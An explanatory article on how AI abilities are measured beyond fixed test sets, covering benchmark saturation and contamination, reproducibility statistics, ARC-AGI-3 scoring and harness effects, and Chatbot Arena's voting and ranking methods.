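# Measuring AI Abilities Without Fixed Test Sets: Games, Human Raters, Trials and Real-World Tasks

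## Why evaluators look beyond fixed test sets, and what it means to repeat a result

An evaluation of an AI system is a procedure for finding out how well the system does something. Researchers usually evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with static benchmarks. A static benchmark gives every system the same fixed set of tasks and scores the answers by the same fixed rule, like a school exam with an answer key. Researchers also have models play unfamiliar games, ask people to vote on or grade what models produce, run randomised trials, pose questions whose answers nobody yet knows, and give an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) one long job in the real world. Most of these methods involve people or events that will be different next time, so a second team cannot simply rerun the same test and compare the numbers.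 The main question about each method is whether that team would still reach roughly the same conclusion.

### What a static benchmark does well

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A model's score is its share of exact matches.

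A computer can mark the answers to a fixed test set, so a run costs little more than generating the model's answers. Every system gets the same questions, so an unusually hard batch affects all of them. Another laboratory can download the questions and run them next year on a newer model.

The error from using only n questions is also easy to calculate. For a model with accuracy s, the standard error is √(s(1−s)/n). At 80% accuracy on 500 questions, that is 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 3.5 points either way. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed.

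### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, lasted unusually long, but in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, described it as "clearly saturated" in the newsletter essay *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on the problem for 60 text benchmarks. They took the best score on each benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divided the gap between them by an estimate of its noise:

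R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ (s₁(1−s₁) + s₅(1−s₅)) / √n ]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means noise could explain the score differences among the top five models. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or above as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on one choice. The formula has √n in the denominator where ordinary sampling theory would have n. The authors used the smaller value so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. For a benchmark of 500 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86%, the index is 0.84 (high) with √n but 0.02 (low) with n. When the authors switched from √n to n across all the benchmarks, the order stayed largely intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ordering from more to less saturated is therefore more reliable than the claim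 that nearly half are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and with private test questions, although only four of the 60 were private. Open-ended answers did not protect a benchmark from saturation better than multiple choice did. Larger test sets saturated less, in part because the saturation index depends on the number of test questions. Saturation can also be good news, because leading models that all score near the top of a sound test may have mastered the task, in which case the test can no longer rank them.

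### Contamination

A high score is weaker evidence of a model's ability when the model's training data includes test material or close copies of it. This problem is called contamination.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real issue, typically a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a code change. Hidden tests then run on the changed code. Some of them failed on the old code and should now pass, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the problem only if all the tests pass.

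In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of what models remembered about the problems. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over up to 15 turns, with varied prompts. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

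Recall of this kind proves exposure, but it does not show how many points of a score come from memory. A stronger hint that memory contributed is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter name that the problem statement did not explicitly specify, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled the software version that introduced the parameter.

### Construct validity

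Those problems were almost impossible because the tests were faulty. This is a separate defect, one of construct validity, which is how far a score measures the ability its makers say it measures. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a programmer who writes a working fix but gives the function another name fails.

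The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Failing all 82 would lower a model's score by 16 points for reasons unrelated to programming skill, and the best score was only 19 points short of 100%. A model that passed some of them may have done so from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but a later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

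Faulty marking makes a test less valid, but a test can also mark every answer correctly and measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in their review came with any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

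Psychologists have long used two checks for whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to maths benchmarks. If several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these tests should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). A maths benchmark that correlates just as strongly with a reading test may be measuring some general quality of the models. Evaluations without an answer key need the same checks, because a win in a game or a voter's approval is also a stand-in for some broader ability, and evaluators have to show that the two are related.

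### Harness and elicitation

Every model is tested through a harness, the software around it that includes prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes an evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, records the steps and grades the results, from an agent harness or scaffold, which processes a model's inputs and manages its tool calls so that it can act as an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) observes that usage of these terms is unsettled. Both can change a score, and "harness" is a convenient word for the two together.

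Such differences can arise even with a fixed list of questions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independently run results, records a major upgrade to the scaffold in February 2026 and covers only the 484 of 500 problems that Epoch validated on its own infrastructure. Scores from after the upgrade are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, or with those from a laboratory that ran all 500 problems.

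Elicitation means getting a system to show what it can do, or a human rater to report what they really think. For a model, this may mean better prompts, more attempts or suitable tools. OpenAI's search for memorized fixes also used elicitation. GPT-5 could adapt its questions after each reply, whereas a single plain question might have missed what the models had memorized. For a human rater, elicitation may mean clear instructions, enough time and a reason to care about the answer. Poor elicitation makes a low score ambiguous, because the system may lack the ability or the evaluators may have failed to bring it out.

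### Three levels of repetition

A result is repeatable if a team reruns its own procedure and gets the same numbers. It passes a harder test if another team gets similar numbers. If the other team's numbers differ but still lead to the same finding, such as the same ranking or the same sign of an effect, the conclusion is reproducible.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, even swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". They also collected 513 cases in which researchers had rerun or rebuilt a language-processing system under conditions as close as possible to the original and obtained a score. Only 77 of the scores, or 15%, were identical to the original.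 Of the rest, 258 were worse and 178 better, and about a quarter of the differences exceeded 5%. These were mostly computer experiments with the same code or data, which should be easy to repeat.

A repeated study can support the original conclusion even when its scores differ. Belz and colleagues describe a study in which Rodrigues and colleagues rebuilt six systems from a 2018 competition in understanding arguments. One system scored exactly as before, and the other five came within 0.036 of their original scores. The ranking of the six was unchanged, so the study succeeded if the ranking is the result to be repeated, even though five of the six attempts failed to match the exact score.

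Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, bases his definition on this point. He calls an experiment reproducible if independent investigators who follow the original team's documentation draw the same conclusions. He distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility. The investigators may match the original outcome, analysis and interpretation; only the analysis and interpretation; or only the interpretation. In an experiment on reading handwritten digits, the outcome is the labels each program assigns to the images, the analysis is the table of error rates, and the interpretation is the conclusion about which program reads better.

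For tests with people or opponents in them, the conclusion is the right thing to compare. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* takes from the science of measurement the rule that repeatability and reproducibility (2021) 

have meaning only relative to stated conditions: someone has to say what stayed the same and what changed. With a file of questions, a second team can hold nearly everything the same. With voters, judges or opponents it cannot. The second team recruits different people, and people learn and tire. Developers update or withdraw the models that served as opponents. A game takes a new course after the first move that differs. Identical numbers would be a coincidence, and a different pool of raters may shift every score without any mistake on either side.

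As Gundersen argues, the more the conditions vary, the more confidence we can have in a matching conclusion, whereas running the same program on the same hardware only means that "someone else pushes a button".

The standard is also easy to meet if the conclusion is vague. Belz and colleagues report that four teams repeated the same study of automatic essay scoring and found similarly large deviations from the original, yet only one called its attempt a failure. Evaluators therefore need to state in advance which ranking or effect they are testing and what would count against it. They also need to keep the claim narrow. Mieskes (2025), in *Responsible Replicable Research*, cites a scheme by Cohen and colleagues that separates a value (a number), a finding (a relationship between values) and a conclusion (a broad inference from the results). A second run can confirm a finding such as "model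 A beat model B", but a conclusion such as "model A reasons better" also needs evidence of construct validity.

The other weakness is that a reproducible result can still be wrong. The data in the argument competition contained accidental clues to the right answers. When Rodrigues and colleagues ran the rebuilt systems on a corrected version, the scores fell sharply.

### Turning wins into scores: Bradley–Terry and Elo

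When models compete in pairs, whether in a game or for a voter's preference, the raw record is a list of wins and losses. The Bradley–Terry model turns that list into one strength score for each competitor. It gives competitor i a positive strength pᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A competitor with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three games out of four. A computer estimates the strengths by searching for the values that make the observed results most probable. Two AI models that never competed against each other can still get comparable scores through opponents they have in common.

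The Elo scale, which comes from chess, is a way of displaying these strengths. The rating is Rᵢ = 400 × log₁₀(pᵢ) plus any constant, which gives

expected score of i against j = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 200 points 0.76, and a lead of 400 points 0.91. Only differences matter, so a rating of 1,500 on one list says nothing about a rating of 1,500 on another unless something ties the two lists together. The model also assumes that one number per competitor is enough. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of strengths can fit.

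Suppose model A is 100 Elo points stronger than model B, and the two play 40 games without draws. The standard error of A's share of wins is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 40), or 0.076, so the 95% interval around 0.64 runs from about 0.49 to 0.79. That range corresponds to an Elo lead of between roughly zero and 230 points, so two careful teams could publish leads of 20 and 200 points for the same pair of models. Yet each team has about a 95% chance of seeing A win more than half the games, so if one team finds A ahead, a second team probably will too.

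A result is less likely to repeat when the gap is small. If A's true lead is 20 points, A comes out ahead in only about 58% of 40-game runs, so a second team could easily get the opposite result. Playing four times as many games would halve the width of the interval.

### How often raters agree

Human judges add a source of variation that games do not have, because two people can look at the same pair of answers and disagree. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give the same judgement, and researchers usually correct it for chance:

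κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who pick the better of two answers agree on 70% of the pairs. Raters who flipped coins would agree on 50%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The way chance agreement is calculated can change the value of kappa. Brennan–Prediger kappa treats every option as equally likely, while Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each option. If two raters both approve 90% of the answers they see, Cohen's formula gives a chance agreement of 82%. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 but a Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.70, so a kappa is hard to interpret unless its formula is named.

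Experts given written instructions do not agree perfectly either. Bean and colleagues had a random sample of 46 benchmark papers coded twice by reviewers in language processing and machine learning, and report a mean Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524 across 30 questions.

A panel's verdict can be stable even when individual raters agree only modestly. Suppose that each rater sides with the prevailing view 82% of the time, independently of the others. Two such raters agree on about 70% of pairs, as in the example above, but a majority of five sides with the prevailing view about 95% of the time. This improvement depends on the raters' independence. If they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, a larger panel will reproduce that bias more reliably.

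### What can replace the answer key

The usual recipe for a reasoning benchmark, according to Epoch AI, is text-only tasks, easy grading, a short time horizon and human experts who still do better than the machine. Its essay recommends giving up at least one of these. Easy grading has already given way in places: at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they applied to human contestants. Other designs put different things in place of the key:

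- Unfamiliar games, as in ARC-AGI-3, use the game's own goal, with human play as the yardstick.
- Crowd voting, as in Chatbot Arena, uses the preferences of members of the public between two answers.
- The Turing test uses a judge's decision about which conversation partner is human.
- Blind grading, as in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, uses professional judgement of finished work.
- Randomised trials use the difference in results between people who have an AI system and people who do not, known as uplift.
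- Forecasting questions and sealed problems use an event or a solution that becomes public only after the models have answered.
- Open-world evaluations, such as those of the CRUX project, use a close study of what an agent did during one or a few long real-world tasks.

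## Unfamiliar games, and how the software around a model changes its score: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of new games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. By contrast, the rules and strategy of chess appear many times in any large language model's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

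The two earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consisted of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation came to believe that models had absorbed the style of these puzzles in training. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the example of Google's Gemini 3, which used the puzzles' number code for colours in its written reasoning ("Green (3)") even though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the benchmark.

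### Games without instructions

Each game is played on a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and the game returns a new frame. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. In the prompt used at release, models were told only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to reply with an action.

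The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a player should need only basic ideas about objects, space, physics and things that act with a purpose. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers judged two games to be probably too similar if one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

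ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps another 55 "fully private" games for its prize competition.

### One game from start to finish

The public game ls20 is a maze-like puzzle. The blog post *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* describes an early preview in which the player had to match the colour, shape and rotation of a target square and reach it. A first-time player doesn't know these rules and might proceed as follows.

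1. The opening frame shows coloured shapes and no text. The player knows which keys are available but not what they do.
2. The player presses a key and compares the new frame with the old one. Whatever moved is probably the thing the player controls.
3. More moves reveal which cells block the way and which objects change something on contact. Mistakes can be costly, because the first level gives the player only three lives.
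4. The player works out the goal. Reaching the target isn't enough without the right colour, shape and rotation.
5. The player plans a short route that makes the necessary changes and then ends at the target.
6. The next level has a new layout, and the player has to apply the rules from the previous one.

The first four steps are mostly exploration and the fifth is execution. The score counts the actions spent on both.

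A program pressing keys at random would win the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. Six of the 13 people who tried the game in ARC Prize's study completed all seven levels.

### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt per game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes.

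A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on this rule, so it is a poor guide to how an individual player does. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten people who played r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35. Across all 25 games, players solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

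### Counting actions

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median. If the number of people is even, it takes the slower of the two in the middle. People who got stuck on the level don't count, so the yardstick is a typical successful player. With h for this human baseline and a for the model's actions,

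level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose a model completes the first four of the seven levels in ls20. It matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2 but takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, so it scores 0.25 on each of those. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 28, or 17%, although it completed more than half the levels. A score of 17% on the whole benchmark therefore doesn't mean a model solved 17% of the games.

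ARC Prize also stops a model that takes more than five times the human median on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a model that finished a level that slowly would earn at most 4% for it. But levels come in order, so a model stopped on level 3 also can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight.

The formula has two versions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the level score at 1.15, while the technical report caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 1.32. Under the technical report's version, one fast level can therefore make up for more slow ones. The baseline also changed in April 2026. Until then it was the second-best player's performance, and ARC Prize found that a lucky early choice could set a standard that others had little chance of matching.

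### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The official scores come from the 55 semi-private games. The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, which uses the new baseline, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the highest score of the models at the March release, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The next generation did not beat the top score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

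Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model on 24 July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with what ARC Prize now calls its Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These figures are not strictly comparable. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it announced a new default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward from turn to turn. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. Most of the rise came after that change, so the new prompt cannot explain much of it. The gap between the last two models is also smaller than it looks, because they were tested at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model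 reasons before it answers. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at "high", while Astra's 62.7% came at "max". At "high", Astra scored 54.8%.

ARC Prize states in its testing policy that it uses a single run, so outsiders can't tell how much a score would change on a second attempt. Astra's results on the Standard harness give some reason to suspect the change could be large, since it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and only 17.5% at low reasoning effort.

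### How a harness can make a model forget

At release, ARC Prize said that its official leaderboard would use no harness, meaning no tools or strategies tailored to the games. It argued that a future general intelligence should not need such help. Scores achieved with a special harness might also reflect the skill of the people who built it. Some software still has to pass the frames to the model, send its actions back to the game, and decide what the model sees of its earlier turns. The dispute that followed was about this last function.

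On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol produces before each action, keeping only the moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Late in a game, the model had its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

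OpenAI turned on two settings in its API. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it, as the official harness does. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

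OpenAI argues that these settings are part of how its models normally work. It trains the models to keep their reasoning and uses both settings in its products, ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without these settings is a poor guide to what customers get. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company, without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair.

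Both arguments are sound, but they support different tests. ARC Prize's original case against harnesses was strongest for harnesses designed around particular games. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no hints about ARC-AGI-3. Human testers also remember what they were thinking one move ago, so removing that memory from a model makes the comparison with people less fair. But each company manages memory differently and hides its models' reasoning. If every model uses its own company's system, the scores compare products, and an outsider cannot tell how much of a gap in scores comes from the model.

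### Astra's two scores

By September ARC Prize had decided to report both kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down any information it will need later. Astra wrote its notes in its own dense shorthand. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was an ordered list of changes to numbered mechanisms. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's own memory features. For Astra, it used the two that OpenAI had recommended, which carry hidden reasoning over between turns and shorten long conversations through compaction.

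ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses and published the results on the same day. The costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
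| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. In the cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write).

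According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. If one team tested Astra with the Standard harness and another used the Provider Adapter, the first would report about 63% and the second nearly 100%. Both scores would be correct, and they would seem to conflict only if the teams didn't name the harness they used. The teams would also draw different conclusions about whether Astra learns these games as efficiently as people do. The first would find that Astra falls well short of a full score. In the Provider Adapter at max effort, however, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which ARC Prize describes as surpassing human parity on its measure.

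That omission soon led to mismatched comparisons. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026). Many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage did the same. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol cannot replace the missing Provider Adapter score, because it comes from the public games.

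The ranking may depend on the harness too. On the Standard harness, Astra leads Opus 5, which leads GPT-5.6 Sol. But the software maker Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, and *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports a perfect score for an agent built on GPT-5.6. If all three models can get close to 100% with enough support, the test no longer separates them under those conditions. But these are the vendors' own claims, and a perfect score on public games proves little about learning. In Bedi's project, for example, a weaker model reached 96.42% using manuals GPT-5.6 had written about the games.

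Harnesses can add abilities beyond memory. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers did not even have a scratch pad.

The comparison with humans counts only actions in the game, so it leaves out thinking time and money. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

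### A fixed set, partly hidden

ARC-AGI-3 still has much in common with a static benchmark. Every system gets the same games and the same scoring rule. What a player sees depends on its actions, but the games are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. As a demonstration, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games simply by replaying human moves. A fixed set can also saturate, and this one did in the Provider Adapter within six months of its release.

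Hidden games protect against replay and against harnesses that fit only the games their builders have seen. ARC Prize saw this kind of overfitting in early tests. Researchers built harnesses with access to only three games, and ARC Prize then ran them on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with and without it. ARC Prize (2026) reports that an entrant in the current prize competition also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

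Even if the test games are secret, a company can generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but outsiders cannot inspect what went into a commercial model's training. In each official test, ARC Prize also sends the semi-private games to the company whose model is being tested. It requires the company to agree to keep no data, but acknowledges that some of the material could leak over time.

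ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores to detect such a leak, but its documents conflict on which set is harder. The technical report describes the hidden games as significantly harder, while the testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the technical report. Until ARC Prize resolves this conflict, a change in the gap will be hard to interpret.

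Hidden games also make independent checks harder. Other teams can download ARC Prize's harness and study its published replays, but they cannot run the semi-private games. The papers *Schema* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026) therefore use the 25 public ones. Repeating a public result also requires the right version of each game, because ARC Prize released new versions of 15 of them when it changed the scoring.

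The construct validity of these games is also uncertain, because a low score on an unseen game could mean that a model fails to discover the rules or that it has trouble reading a grid. *DiG-bench* (2026), another test of learning new games, tries to separate the two with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. These match the originals only approximately, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's near-perfect score amounts to artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

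## Votes from the public: Chatbot Arena

Requests such as writing a polite letter or planning a holiday have no win condition that a program could check. Chatbot Arena instead has the person who made the request compare two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. It then combines the votes into a public ranking.

The site began in 2023 as an academic project and later became LMArena. It incorporated as a company in April 2025 and renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026, according to Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)*. When it changed its name, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month. Preqin's investor profile, *Arena*, gives the legal name as Arena Intelligence, Inc. and the founders as Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica.

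Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*, and put in another $200 million in October. It earns money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. LMArena (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. By June, annualized revenue from this business had reached $100 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. Arena therefore ranks some of its own customers, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that it favours them. Outsiders can check part of its work because it publishes its ranking code and some of the votes.

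### One vote from start to finish

Suppose a user opens Arena's battle mode and asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Arena picks two models. Its testing policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least one of them to be publicly available. The other may be an unreleased model under a codename. Arena usually gives public models equal chances of selection, but it raises the chances of new and leading ones.

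The user reads the two answers side by side and votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible don't count towards the ranking, and people may vote as often as they like. Software then discards some votes, such as those where an answer gave away the model's identity. Since September 2025 it has also removed the votes of users whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

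A computer fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the remaining votes and converts the resulting strengths to the Elo scale, which needs a fixed point. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Chatbot Arena fixed the score of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114 and scored the others relative to it. If the winner of the landlord letter has won about half of 1,000 earlier votes, this vote adds roughly a third of a point to its score.

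The Bradley–Terry model only handles wins and losses, so Arena counts each win or loss twice, and each tie as one win and one loss. Suppose models A and B meet 100 times, with 40 wins for A, 25 for B and 35 ties. A then has 115 wins out of 200 and a lead of 53 points. If Arena dropped the ties, A would have 40 wins out of 65 and a lead of 82 points. A ranks first either way, but a team that dropped ties would publish a noticeably larger gap.

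A new model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Arena shows each model's score, its raw rank and its rank spread, which is the range of places the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of this model's interval. For example, if A's interval is 1,492 to 1,508, B's is 1,489 to 1,501 and C's is 1,475 to 1,485, then A and B each have a spread of 1 to 2, and C is third. Arena treats A and B as tied, although A has the higher raw rank.

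### Adjusting for length and style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or neatly laid out. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, introduced an adjustment for four features of an answer: its length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. The adjustment adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in headings) + b₃ × (difference in bold text) + b₄ × (difference in list items)

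The computer estimates the strengths and the four b values together from the votes. Suppose it finds that an answer gains the equivalent of 30 Elo points when it is twice as long as its rival. A model that has an unadjusted score of 1,480 and typically writes twice as much as its opponents would then drop to about 1,450. The adjusted score estimates how the model would do if both answers had the same length and layout.

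Whether that is the right question depends on why voters like long answers. The adjustment removes a bias if voters mistake length for quality, but if longer answers are more complete, it also removes some of the quality. It is impossible to tell which is happening from the votes alone. The adjustment also doesn't cover features that nobody has measured, such as flattery. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard because style affected votes there differently.

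Arena used the same technique in May 2026, when it began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into comparisons between two models. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias. These chats also brought longer and harder prompts, so the mixture of tasks behind the scores changed along with the voting conditions.

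### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-known criticism of the site comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that a few large companies had been testing many versions of their models under codenames before any reached the public leaderboard. A company could see how its variants scored, release the one it liked best and withdraw the rest without their scores ever appearing. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the site. The study combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025.

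The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters anyone can download) together got 29.7%. On some days the site selected models from OpenAI or Google for up to 34% of battles, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. More battles make a model's score more precise and show its developer more of what Arena's users ask and which answers they prefer, which the developer can use for training.

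Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data to see how much such training helps. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

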